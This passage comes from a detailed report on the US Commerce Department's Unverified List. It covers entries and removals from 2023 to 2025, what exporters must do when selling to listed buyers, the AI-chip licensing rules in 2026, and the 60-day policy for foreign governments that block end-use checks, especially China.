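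The first three companies came off the list within five months of being added. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2023), which announced removals that August, names two aviation companies called Smart Cakrawala, one in Indonesia and one in Singapore, and Odak Kimya in Türkiye. In January 2024, BIS removed Skymount Drones in Canada and Delma Industrial Supply in the United Arab Emirates. It removed Guangzhou Trusme Electronics Technology in July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Unverified List; Additions and Removals* (2024). The last two, Shengwei Technology in China and Al Gihaz in Saudi Arabia, came off that October, about 19 months after they were listed.

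Small Leopard Electronics is the only one BIS is known to have added to the Entity List in that period. BIS added it on October 23, 2024, but did not take it off the Unverified List until April 25, 2025, so the company was on both lists for six months. The overlap was longer for two Russian companies, Radiofizika and Voentelecom, which BIS put on the Entity List in June 2022 and left on the Unverified List until August 2023. An exporter who finds a buyer on the Unverified List should therefore also search the stricter Entity List.

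All 14 Chinese entries had an address in Hong Kong, and ten shared an address with at least one other company in the group. Trusme and Shengwei, for instance, used the same room on Nathan Road and the same warehouse unit near the border as Sunway Technology Electronics. BIS cleared Trusme and Shengwei, but Sunway was still on the list in April 2025. Small Leopard shared two addresses with ECOM International, which remained on the Unverified List after Small Leopard moved to the Entity List.

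An exporter who searched for the name "ECOM International" would find a company that BIS could not verify, but a search for its address would also turn up a company on the Entity List, which is a much stronger warning. The shared address gives the exporter a reason to ask whether the two companies are connected. It does not prove that they have the same owner, since many small Hong Kong firms use the office of a company that handles registrations and mail.

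After two years, BIS had established the legitimacy of a quarter of the group and moved one company to a stricter list. The other 23 parties, almost three quarters of the group, were still on the list, which suggests that a listing rarely leads to a quick resolution. Those 23 had not necessarily diverted anything. Some may never have asked for removal, and BIS may not have tried to visit others again.

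### Who joined the list from December 2023 to April 2025

BIS added another 52 parties in four rounds over the next two years. More than half were in China.

| Additions | Number | Destinations | Electronics or server firms, judging by names and addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 13 | China 13 | Fulian Precision Electronics (Tianjin), Nanning Fulian Fu Gui, Plexus (Xiamen) |
| July 2024 | 13 | China 8, Türkiye 2, Cyprus 1, Kyrgyzstan 1, United Arab Emirates 1 | Hongkong Delta Electronics Technology, Shenzhen Xianhexin Electronics |
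| October 2024 | 8 | China 3, Germany 2, Türkiye 2, Pakistan 1 | Skytop Electronics |
| April 2025 | 18 | Finland 6, China 5, Türkiye 3, Kazakhstan 2, Italy 1, United Kingdom 1 | Possibly Inter-Traid Electro, in Kazakhstan |

The two Fulian companies are the most likely to be server makers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Unverified List* (2023) gives Nanning Fulian's address as a Foxconn industrial park. Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, is one of the world's largest server makers. BIS cleared both companies in July 2024, less than seven months after listing them.

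At least three of the other additions had addresses in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market district, where small traders deal in all kinds of components. These firms look more like chip resellers. But BIS did not name the goods involved in any of the failed checks, so the notices alone don't link any of the 52 entries to AI chips.

By April 2025, BIS had cleared seven of the 13 companies it listed in December 2023, compared with two of the 14 Chinese companies it listed in March 2023. The December companies all had addresses in mainland China, and several were manufacturers. One possible explanation is that a factory is easy to find and has records to show. Another is that some of these companies had done nothing wrong and had only been waiting for the Chinese government to allow a visit. BIS does not publish why it listed each company, so it is not possible to tell from the notices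 whether either explanation is right.

The additions also suggest which routes BIS was checking. Finland, Kazakhstan and Türkiye are more plausible as routes to Russia than as places to buy AI servers for China. None of the 52 was in Malaysia or Singapore, and only one, a shipping company, was in the United Arab Emirates. Although six additions at once were in an EU member state, BIS has said that the list is not a sanction against any country.

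After the April 2025 changes, the Unverified List had about 185 entries. China, including Hong Kong, had 102 and the United Arab Emirates had 29, but Malaysia had only three and Singapore one. An exporter who screens a new data center company in Kuala Lumpur against this list will almost certainly find no match.

The older Hong Kong entries show how much work it can take to track a single buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Ling Ao Electronic Technology in January 2015 and had revised its entry four times by April 2019. The entry now has three company names and nine addresses. In other cases, a new company appeared at an old address. One room in the Lockhart Centre, an office building in Wan Chai, appears in the entries of companies that BIS listed in 2016, 2019 and 2020.

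### No known revision since April 2025

The changes of April 25, 2025 appear to be the most recent. If BIS has made none since, then by early December 2026 the list had gone more than 19 months without an addition or a removal, the longest gap since BIS restarted it in 2014. The previous longest gap was about 15 months, from June 2019 to October 2020.

The gap matters more for the Unverified List than it might for a law or a treaty, because trading companies can open and close within a year. Companies listed in April 2025 may have closed, and companies that failed checks in 2026 do not appear. A legitimate company that passed a check after April 2025 would still be waiting to be removed.

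BIS has not made up for this by using the Entity List. It added 61 entities in September and October 2025, and some of the 23 parties left from March 2023 could be among them. The additions then stopped, and Miller & Chevalier counted none in the first half of 2026. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a list loses value when it stops growing, because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries.

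When BIS agreed in March 2026 to nominate parties more consistently, it had apparently not published a new name for almost a year, even though the number of checks was growing. It would be surprising if none of the buyers it failed to verify after April 2025 belonged on the list. BIS may be nominating parties without publishing their names, or relying on its watch list instead. In either case, exporters do not get the warning that a public listing would give them.

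## Selling to a listed buyer

An exporter can still sell to a company on the Unverified List. Depending on the goods, the exporter must either apply for a license or get the company to sign a statement, and must keep records that BIS can ask to see. The same duties apply to anyone who reexports goods from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country, so they cover a distributor in Singapore as well as a manufacturer in California.

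### Screening the parties

The exporter starts by searching the Consolidated Screening List for every party to the deal, including any freight forwarder. Weeks may pass between an order and its shipment, so it makes sense to repeat the search on the day the goods leave.

The exporter should search addresses as well as names. A listed company stays listed if it moves, and BIS told users of an earlier version of the list that its warning applied to a listed party anywhere in the country shown. An unlisted company at a listed company's address is not itself subject to the restrictions.

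In FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List*, the export compliance consultant Paul DiVecchio advises staff to tell their export compliance officer about any match with the list. He calls this critical when the match involves a remote facility, an overseas affiliate or a reseller. In those cases, the person who finds the match may work far from anyone who knows the rules.

### License exceptions and the red flag

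If a party to a transaction matches an entry on the Unverified List, the exporter cannot use any license exception for that transaction. The ban is in section 740.2(a)(17), under *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR. If the listed party is only a freight forwarder, the exporter may be able to hire another one and still use the exception.

A listing is also a red flag, which the exporter has to resolve before going ahead with the sale. The duties BIS created in 2013 apply in addition to the rest of the EAR, so a signed statement does not protect an exporter that knows the goods are going somewhere prohibited.

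If the order is for servers, the exporter could contact the end user directly and ask for proof that the site has enough power and cooling. It could also ask the listed company what happened to its earlier purchases. A legitimate company may not know why BIS listed it, but it should have invoices and delivery records. If the answers are poor, the exporter should not ship. DiVecchio recommends reporting a suspicious transaction to the local Office of Export Enforcement.

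### The Unverified List statement

If the sale needs no license, the exporter must obtain an Unverified List statement before shipping. The listed party provides it, even if that party is only the forwarder and somebody else will use the goods. The eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* requires a written, signed and dated document with six parts:

1. **Identity.** The party gives its name, its phone and fax numbers, its email and website, and the name and title of the person signing. It must also give its full shipping, corporate and end-user addresses if they differ. A post office box is not enough, because an officer needs somewhere to visit.
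2. **Compliance.** The party agrees not to put the goods to a prohibited use or pass them to a prohibited destination, use or user. It would then find it hard to plead ignorance of US rules.
3. **End use.** The party declares what the goods are for, who will use them and in which country they will end up. This gives BIS a specific claim to check.
4. **End-use checks.** The party agrees to cooperate with checks on this sale and on its other transactions of the past five years.
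5. **Records.** The party agrees to hand over copies of the statement and of the other export records that the EAR requires it to keep.
6. **Authority.** The person signing certifies that they can legally bind the party.

The promise to accept checks is the most valuable part. It covers any item subject to the EAR in any transaction the company took part in over the past five years, whoever supplied the item. A company that signs for ten office servers therefore also agrees to answer questions about the AI servers it bought from another supplier three years ago. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to settle its earlier concerns about a company along with any concerns about the new sale. The company must help the check take place on time and give full and accurate information about where the goods went. The Bureau had also proposed a promise to accept pre-license checks, but dropped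 it because exporters use the statement only when there is no license.

A listed buyer's promise to allow an end-use check is much less reliable if the company plans to close next month. A company that wants to stay in business has more reason to keep the promise, because BIS can treat a refusal as grounds for adding it to the Entity List. But even a willing company can't keep the promise if its government forbids the check.

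BIS does not automatically receive the statement. The exporter keeps it on file, and BIS has to ask for it.

### Filing and keeping a log

BIS does receive the electronic export information, a record of the shipment that the exporter files in the government's Automated Export System. Exporters normally have to file only if a shipment needs a license or is worth more than a set amount. Under section 758.1(b)(8), they must file for physical exports involving a listed party whatever the value, even if the goods are going to Canada. This changes little for AI servers, which are worth far more than the usual threshold, but it matters more for cheap spare parts.

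DiVecchio expects these filings to make violations easier for BIS to detect. That is plausible for goods leaving the United States, but the filing rule does not cover reexports. If a distributor in Singapore resells servers to a listed company in Hong Kong, it needs the statement but files nothing in the US system, so BIS may never learn of the sale. This is a serious gap for AI hardware, much of which is made in Asia and resold by distributors there.

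The filing requirement has smaller gaps too. Exporters don't have to file for software and technology they send electronically, although the other restrictions still apply. BIS's 2013 notice requires the filing when a listed company is an intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user, so a sale in which the listed company is only the purchaser may not require one, though an exporter who is unsure can file anyway.

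One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same items between the same parties, as long as the names, descriptions and ECCNs remain correct. If the buyer switches to a different server model, the exporter needs a new statement. When a statement covers several shipments, the exporter must keep a log that matches each shipment to its statement. The exporter must keep the statements and the log for the EAR's retention period, normally five years.

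### Goods already on their way

When BIS lists a company, some of the company's orders may already be on the way to a port. BIS has included a savings clause in the listing notice that gives these shipments a grace period of about a month.

BIS added 33 Chinese parties to the list on February 8, 2022. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the old rules still applied to goods under an actual order if, on that date, they were on the dock for loading, on a lighter (a barge that carries cargo out to a ship), aboard the exporting carrier or aboard a carrier heading for the port of export. The goods also had to leave by midnight on March 10. Servers still in the seller's warehouse on February 8 did not qualify, even if the buyer had paid for them.

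Grace period dates differ from notice to notice, so an exporter has to read the notice that listed its customer. For the parties that BIS added in October 2022, the Federal Register gives a grace period from October 7 to November 7. The grace period does not protect a sale that is illegal for another reason, and BIS can order a carrier to unload or return goods from such a sale at any port of call.

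### One buyer, three orders

Suppose a Hong Kong trading company on the Unverified List places three orders with a US server manufacturer. It names a local film studio, which is not on any list, as the end user.

| Order | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 20 office servers without AI processors | No license; the manufacturer can ship at once | Signed statement before shipment, export filing, and a log if the statement covers later shipments |
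| (b) 20 rendering machines with less powerful advanced processors | License exception, after notice to BIS | License application; no statement |
| (c) 20 AI servers with Nvidia H200 processors | License application | License application; no statement |

For the office servers, the trading company signs the statement and names the studio as the end user. The manufacturer can ship the next morning if it has no unanswered doubts about the deal. BIS doesn't approve the sale or read the statement first, so it has no chance to stop the shipment. It does get a named end user and a promise to cooperate with checks on past purchases.

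The rendering machines might qualify for License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which covers certain less powerful chips for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. JD Supra's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations* describes it as covering chips that are not for data centers. According to the National Law Review, the exporter notifies BIS, and the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale can use the exception or needs a license. Because BIS would have seen this sale anyway, the manufacturer mainly loses a quick answer.

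The November 2026 rule removed several license exceptions introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced. The NAC exception dates from 2023, so it should still be available, but an exporter should confirm this before relying on it.

A listing matters more for license exceptions that require no advance notice. As of July 2026, for example, manufacturers could use License Exception RPL to send replacement parts for AI servers and License Exception TSU to send some software. If a customer with AI servers is added to the Unverified List, the manufacturer can no longer use either exception for that customer and would need a license to replace a failed processor.

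For the H200 servers, the listing does not change the manufacturer's legal duties, but it gives officials a good reason to run a pre-license check or deny the application. If the trading company passes the check, BIS could remove it from the list.

### The chip rules in December 2026

Most sales of advanced AI chips to listed companies now resemble the H200 order, because rules other than the Unverified List's already require a license.

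In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Exporters still need a license. The chips must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must meet conditions on security, testing and production. BIS also caps the volume going to China at 50 percent of US sales and requires customer screening. A buyer that BIS could not verify will have trouble showing that it can screen its own customers.

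On May 31, 2026, BIS reminded exporters that the license requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that this has been the rule since November 2023, but that some exporters were unsure whether it still applied after BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the reminder settled the question.

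Since November 2026, exporters have also needed a license for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for chips bound for data centers that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another country of concern. Morrison Foerster puts the data center threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-processor servers.

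If a data center starts supplying that much computing power to such companies after delivery, its owner or operator needs a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

The Unverified List does not cover renting. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A listed company that only rents time on someone else's servers receives no goods, so a data center does not seem to need a statement from it. The November rule applies to the largest Chinese customers whether or not they are on the list.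 A listed company that rents 100 processors in Malaysia would probably fall under neither restriction, unless the data center's other Chinese customers push the total over the threshold.

### Where a listing still matters for AI chips

A listing is nearly redundant for sales of advanced AI chips to China, including Hong Kong, and for most sales to the five countries that BIS added in November. The exporter needs a license anyway, and BIS can refuse it whether or not the buyer is listed. More than half of the list's entries are in these places.

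The listing has more effect in countries where chips normally ship without a license. Germany and Finland both have companies on the list. A listed company there with no parent in China or another country of concern could buy H200 servers without a license, but it would have to sign the statement and agree to checks. Without the listing, BIS would have no such promise from the buyer.

The November rule's exclusion for US-headquartered companies also lets an American cloud company receive chips at its data center in Malaysia without a license, as long as the exporter reports the sale. If a listed Malaysian forwarder handles the delivery, the exporter has to get a statement from that forwarder or use a different forwarder.

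The United Arab Emirates may become the most important case. It already has many entries on the list, and in July 2026 BIS published a rule giving the country more favorable treatment, which Varghese reports in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* eases access to AI chips. If the rule lets an exporter use a license exception, the exporter can't use it for a listed buyer and needs BIS approval for the sale. If no license is necessary, the listed buyer only has to sign the statement.

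The list affects AI chip sales most in places the US government otherwise trusts and least in Hong Kong, where BIS has listed more trading companies than anywhere else.

### How compliance goes wrong

A buyer's name may not match its entry on the list. Software that checks only for exact matches will miss a different spelling or a translated name, and some listed companies, such as Ling Ao Electronic Technology, have gone by several names.

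The US software company Cadence Design Systems sold chip design tools to a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know this was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Miller & Chevalier report that Cadence admitted 61 violations in 2025 and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. Cadence's lawyers had spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer, but exports to another associated company continued. An exporter that finds an alias therefore needs to check its other customers for the same connection.

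Unlisted intermediaries are harder to catch. A listed company can ask an associate to order in the associate's own name. If the exporter knows the listed company will receive the goods, the restrictions apply. If the associate hides this, screening will find nothing, and the exporter will treat the sale as ordinary. The exporter can also make the mistake of screening the buyer but not the forwarder the buyer chose.

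A sales assistant with no authority to commit the company might sign the statement because the buyer is in a hurry. The statement would then be invalid, and the exporter would break the rules by shipping without a valid one. The certificate of authority helps only a little, because the signer is certifying their own authority. For a large order, the exporter could ask for an extract from the company register showing that the signer is a director, or for a written authorization from a director.

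A properly signed statement can still be false. Miller & Chevalier note that recent enforcement cases have involved front companies and falsified end-user statements. An exporter should compare the statement with everything else it knows about the order. If a company declares that 20 AI servers are for a film studio in Hong Kong but asks for delivery to a warehouse near the mainland border, the exporter has a new red flag to resolve.

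### Whether suppliers stop selling

A listing could hurt a company far more than the legal requirements alone would if suppliers stopped dealing with it. There is some evidence that this happens, but it is thin.

The best-known case is WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms. When BIS listed it in February 2022, its Hong Kong shares fell by more than 20 percent in a day. Investors evidently expected serious damage, though the fall does not show that suppliers stopped selling. Some investors may have confused the list with the Entity List or feared a stricter listing would follow. BIS removed Wuxi Biologics Co., Ltd. that October, after verifying its bona fides. WuXi was a large, publicly traded manufacturer with strong reasons to clear its name, so its experience is a poor guide to what happens to a small trading company.

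DiVecchio, a consultant, says some exporters may decide to refuse the business after a match, but gives no figures on how many do. BIS expected only a minimal increase in burdens and costs when it changed the list in October 2022, but that estimate concerned paperwork and did not count lost sales.

BIS could measure the effect of a listing better than anyone. It could use export filings to compare the value of exports to each company before and after its listing, and then compare the change with that at similar companies it did not list. No such comparison appears to be public. Even this method would miss resales between foreign countries, and some listed companies would have bought less even without the listing.

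A supplier can sometimes help a listed customer get off the list when the host government blocks a check. In 2013 BIS gave the example of a US exporter that visits the customer at the customer's request and supplies enough information to resolve BIS's questions.

AI chip sellers probably differ in how they respond to a listed buyer. A big manufacturer with more orders than it can fill loses little by turning the buyer away, and it has a reputation to protect. A small broker in Hong Kong with servers already in its warehouse has more reason to accept the order, and may skip the required statement or license.

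## When a foreign government blocks the check

BIS cannot inspect a company in mainland China unless the Chinese government approves and schedules the visit, even if the company is willing. On October 7, 2022, BIS adopted a policy to discourage such delays. A foreign government has 60 days to allow a check before BIS moves to put the company on the Unverified List. If the government still hasn't allowed the check after another 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on the much stricter Entity List.

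### Two periods of 60 days

Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary for export enforcement, set out the policy in a memo to staff. The trade lawyer Camille Edwards (2022) describes its two steps in *New BIS Policy Cracks Down on Uncooperative Foreign Governments*. If the check has not happened within 60 days of BIS requesting it, staff begin the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the company is then listed because of its government's lack of cooperation, and 60 more days pass after the listing without a check, staff begin the process of adding it to the Entity List.

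Each deadline marks when staff start the listing process, not when a listing takes effect. Suppose BIS asks on March 1 to visit a factory in Suzhou and gets no answer. On April 30, staff start work on an Unverified List entry. If the entry takes effect on May 20, the second period runs until July 19, when staff start the process of adding the factory to the Entity List. The factory could still be on the Entity List within five or six months of the original request, which it may never have heard about.

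For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period ran from October 7 to December 6, 2022. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* reports that this applied to every party then on the list. *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, by the law firm Akin Gump, is less sure, because the policy concerns only parties whose governments blocked a check, and BIS does not publish which parties those are. The period should not have applied to a trading company that could not be checked only because it had vanished from its office.

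BIS can extend a deadline if it thinks the government has a good excuse. Axelrod expected such cases to be rare.

### Listing a company for what its government does

BIS could not add anyone to the Entity List on the basis of the memo alone, because the regulations also had to allow it. It therefore amended section 744.11, which sets out the grounds for additions, on the same day. The section's heading and opening text now also refer to entities "at significant risk" of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. According to BIS's Federal Register notice, the new wording is for cases where the risk comes from the host government's actions rather than the company's own.

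BIS also added an example to the section's list of grounds. It covers a company on the Unverified List whose government shows a "sustained lack of cooperation" in scheduling and completing a check. The End-User Review Committee must also be concerned enough to believe that reviewing exports to the company in advance would help BIS prevent violations.

BIS argued that it cannot prevent diversion without timely checks, so a government that deliberately blocks them is acting against US interests. That is a reasonable complaint about the government but a weaker reason to restrict the company, because a company does not become more likely to divert goods when an official in Beijing ignores a request for a check.

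The better argument for the policy is that it pressures foreign governments, because companies that need American goods will ask their government to let the inspectors in. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, said the goal "was to drive better behavior from countries that were not allowing these checks", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*.

This pressure on the foreign government harms the company, and could keep harming it after the government allows the check. A majority of the committee can add the company to the Entity List, but removal takes a unanimous vote, so the company could pass its check and stay listed if one agency objects. The policy also gives the foreign government some influence over which companies are harmed, since that government decides which visits to schedule first.

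### What remains discretionary

The 60-day deadlines are in the memo, not in section 744.11, so BIS could change them without amending the regulation. The regulation allows BIS to add a party to the Entity List because of blocked checks but does not require it.

The memo told staff to start the process at each deadline. A year later, BIS official Matthew Axelrod described the policy more loosely, telling a House subcommittee that BIS "may" list the company at each step (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023). Even when staff put a case forward, the committee can vote against it. If it votes to add the company, it also decides which items will need a license and how strictly officials will review applications.

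An exporter may not know that this is happening to a customer. Akin Gump advises companies to find ways to learn about check requests through their foreign business partners, particularly those in China. A supplier's sales contract could, for example, require the customer to report such requests. This would help only if the customer knew about the request, and it may not know if the government never passed the request on.

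### What happened to the listed companies

BIS made several large changes to the Chinese part of the list between February 2022 and August 2023. The figures below come from the published rules.

| Date | Change | Chinese parties |
|---|---|---|
| February 8, 2022 | Added to the Unverified List | 33 |
| October 7, 2022 | Added to the Unverified List | 31 |
| October 7, 2022 | Removed after verification | 9 |
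| December 16, 2022 | Removed after verification | 26 |
| December 16, 2022 | Moved to the Entity List for other reasons | 1 |
| August 22, 2023 | Removed after verification | 27 |

The 31 parties added in October 2022 included universities, optics companies and Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large maker of memory chips. In April 2024 Kevin Kurland, the deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the Senate that BIS had listed 31 Chinese parties in 2023 because checks were not scheduled on time (Kurland, 2024). The numbers match the rules only if he meant fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022. If he did, the second 60-day period applied to all 31.

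On December 16, 2022, ten days after the deadline for parties already on the Unverified List, BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List, the first moved there under the policy. Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) names a branch of the port operator Rosmorport and Tavrida Microelectronics among them. Exporters then needed a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS would review applications under a policy of denial. But Russia already faced sweeping export controls over its invasion of Ukraine, so its government had little to gain by admitting inspectors. The move showed that BIS would carry out its threat where the consequences for the United States were very small.

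*Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) gives the number of Chinese parties cleared that day as 25, not 26. The difference is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes chipmaking machines. BIS verified its bona fides and took it off the Unverified List, but on the same day the committee put it on the Entity List, which carries much tighter restrictions, for acquiring US goods in support of China's military modernization.

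Yangtze Memory also went onto the Entity List that day, but for reasons unrelated to a blocked check, according to the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The agencies on the committee had information that the company might divert goods to parties on the list, including the telecom company Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. US lawmakers had been asking for the listing for months.

### How strictly BIS applied the deadline to China

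A comparison of the names in the three rules shows that, of the 31 parties from October 2022, BIS had verified 11 by December 16 and removed another 11 the following August. It also moved Yangtze Memory to the Entity List. The other eight, including Wuhan Institute of Biological Products and Ningbo III Lasers, appear in neither set of removals.

The 11 parties removed in August 2023 had been on the Unverified List for 319 days. Under the memo, staff should have started the Entity List process for any of them still waiting for a check on December 6, 2022. Some may have had their check by then and waited months for the paperwork. BIS may have granted extensions, or the committee may have declined to act. Neither the December nor the August rule moved any Chinese company to the Entity List because of a blocked check.

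BIS seems to have held off on the second step, adding companies to the Entity List, as long as China kept scheduling visits. That makes sense if the aim is to get inspectors into companies, because an addition would have given China a reason to stop cooperating. But it also means that BIS has little record of carrying out the threat against China, the policy's main target.

### Whether the policy changed China's behavior

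BIS gives the policy full credit for China's cooperation. Axelrod testified that China had not allowed a check in more than two years before the change, that the policy "led directly to improved cooperation", and that BIS completed over 130 checks in China in the following year. This record number cleared the backlog. By mid-2023 the count had already passed 90, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*.

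The claim that there had been no checks for two years is wrong. *Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified' trade list* (Freifeld, 2022), a Reuters article, reported that Chinese authorities let a US officer inspect at least one company in Wuxi in late June 2022, more than three months before the policy. A Commerce Department official hoped that an officer would soon get into Anhui province too. That seems to have happened, because at least four of the nine parties BIS removed from the list on October 7 were in Anhui, judging by their names. BIS announced the policy the same day, so the policy cannot have caused the checks that led to those removals.

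The drug company WuXi Biologics was already working to get its subsidiaries off the list before the policy existed. BIS had listed two of them in February 2022. The company expected an inspection that April, but COVID-19 disrupted it. In June it told investors that it hoped to resolve one listing by September and the other by the end of the year. BIS removed the first subsidiary on October 7 and the second on December 16, close to the dates the company had given.

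The pandemic is the main alternative explanation for the delayed checks. The Commerce official who spoke in June 2022 blamed China's zero-COVID rules for most of the delay over the previous two years, but said there had been some chances to do checks. WuXi Biologics also blamed the pandemic when BIS listed it. The company said it had never resold the US-controlled items it bought, which were bioreactor controllers and certain filters.

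China lifted most of its domestic COVID restrictions on December 7, 2022, and ended quarantine for arriving travelers on January 8, 2023. Visits would probably have become much more frequent in 2023 even if BIS had done nothing.

China's reopening came too late to explain the first burst of checks. BIS cleared 26 Chinese parties in the ten weeks after it announced the policy, compared with nine in the roughly 14 weeks after the first visit to Wuxi. BIS had added 11 of the 26 to the list only on October 7, apparently because China had not scheduled their checks, so it must have verified them within 70 days. Zero-COVID was in force for nearly all of that time. China probably hurried at that moment at least partly because of the new deadline.

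The earlier listings probably mattered too. BIS had added 33 Chinese parties in February 2022, before there was any deadline, and Axelrod said at the time that this was a signal to the Chinese government about scheduling checks. Akin Gump found that seven of the nine parties BIS cleared in October came from that group. The other two had been listed since 2019. China or BIS seems to have given priority to recently listed companies.

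Most likely, the February listings and the easing of local lockdowns restarted the visits, the October policy sped them up, and the reopening made it easier to continue. The policy helped, but BIS is wrong to treat it as the whole cause. Its effect was also limited, since Russia did not give way.

### Yearly checks for China and Hong Kong

The June 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General gives yearly figures for post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong combined.

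| Fiscal year | Exports | Post-shipment verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

BIS selected more shipments for verification in fiscal 2023, the first year of the policy, than in the previous three years combined. The number fell by 27 percent in fiscal 2024 but was still more than twice the 2020 level.

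These figures count the checks BIS selected, and 23 of the 642 never took place. The figures for 2020 to 2022 don't show that China was letting inspectors in during those years, and many of those visits may have happened only once the backlog began to clear. The increase in 2023 was also partly BIS's choice, because staff had more reason to select Chinese shipments once they expected permission to visit.

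The total of 238 is consistent with Axelrod's figure of over 130 for the same year. Axelrod counted completed checks at Chinese companies, including some checks that BIS must have requested earlier, while the auditors counted newly selected checks and included Hong Kong. The difference between the two figures is therefore not the number of checks in Hong Kong.

The number of visits fell in 2024, perhaps because the backlog was gone and BIS needed fewer, or perhaps because it shifted staff to Russian cases. The audit figures end in September 2024, so they don't show whether China kept cooperating in 2025 and 2026.

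### Visits on China's terms

China has blocked checks and then relented before. *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reports that the Chinese had frustrated American inspectors for years before the two governments reached an agreement. According to *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), they agreed on procedures for end-use visits in April 2004. That October the head of BIS, Kenneth Juster, said that the visits had become more routine. In December 2022 Estevez said that China's Commerce Ministry had become "more forthcoming", but that this was not the first such change of attitude and what mattered was how long it would last.

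The ministry approves and schedules every visit. In public, it treats the listings as an attack on trade and the checks as a matter for cooperation. After the October 2022 announcements, it accused the United States of "technological bullying" but welcomed the nine removals and said the two sides could find a solution that benefited both, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes New US Export Controls*. In effect, China will let inspectors in after talks between governments, but it does not accept that the United States has a right to inspect.

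Critics in Washington think China's conditions leave the checks with little value. In December 2023 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a report on BIS that urged the Commerce Department to renegotiate its agreement with China or restrict exports further. Law firm summaries of the report describe three conditions:

- Chinese authorities must consent to each check.
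- A check must take place within 180 days of shipment, whereas officers in other countries can often check goods up to five years later (Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach*).
- BIS may have only one full-time export control officer in China (Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*).

The 180-day limit can expire before the two 60-day periods in BIS's policy do. If BIS requests a check 70 days after a shipment and China does not answer, the second period ends 190 days after the shipment. BIS could then still escalate against the company, but it would have lost the right to inspect those goods. The limit also weakens the Unverified List statement, in which a listed buyer agrees to checks on the past five years of transactions. A Chinese buyer can sign in good faith and still be unable to let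 an officer inspect a server shipped two years ago.

It is not clear how strictly China enforces the 180-day limit. BIS says it cleared a backlog of more than two years in fiscal 2023, and many of those goods must have arrived well over 180 days before the checks. China may have waived the rule, or it may count only the days between the shipment and the request for a check.

The limit of one officer could matter even more. Export control officers averaged about 135 checks each in fiscal 2025, roughly the number BIS completed in China in its record year. Unless China also admits visiting teams, BIS may not be able to do many more than 130 checks a year there, however willing the ministry is. The extra officers that BIS wants Congress to fund would then have to work elsewhere.

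Coonen, a former Defense Department official, also wants Congress to require a new agreement. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023) reports that Coonen proposed giving agencies at least 90 days, instead of 30, to review some exports to China, partly so that officers have time for pre-license checks.

An officer may also learn less from a visit that the host government has arranged. A company with weeks of notice can tidy its records, and one that has passed on some of its servers might borrow others to fill the racks. WuXi Biologics (2022) describes its own check as completed "in coordination with" the ministry. If an official is in the room, employees may be reluctant to mention a military customer.

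The ministry can also decide the order of visits, so it could send inspectors to universities and well-run factories first and doubtful companies last. The parties removed from the list include many universities and manufacturers, which is consistent with this, but BIS had itself chosen to list them. BIS has published the names of companies that passed, but not the results of all 130 checks, so outsiders cannot tell how often a visit to China uncovered a problem.

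Despite these weaknesses, the visits have some value because an officer can confirm that a factory exists and that a large machine is in it, which a remote review of paperwork cannot do. A favorable result is much better evidence about a bolted-down machine tool than about a crate of AI processors.

### Hong Kong and other transit hubs

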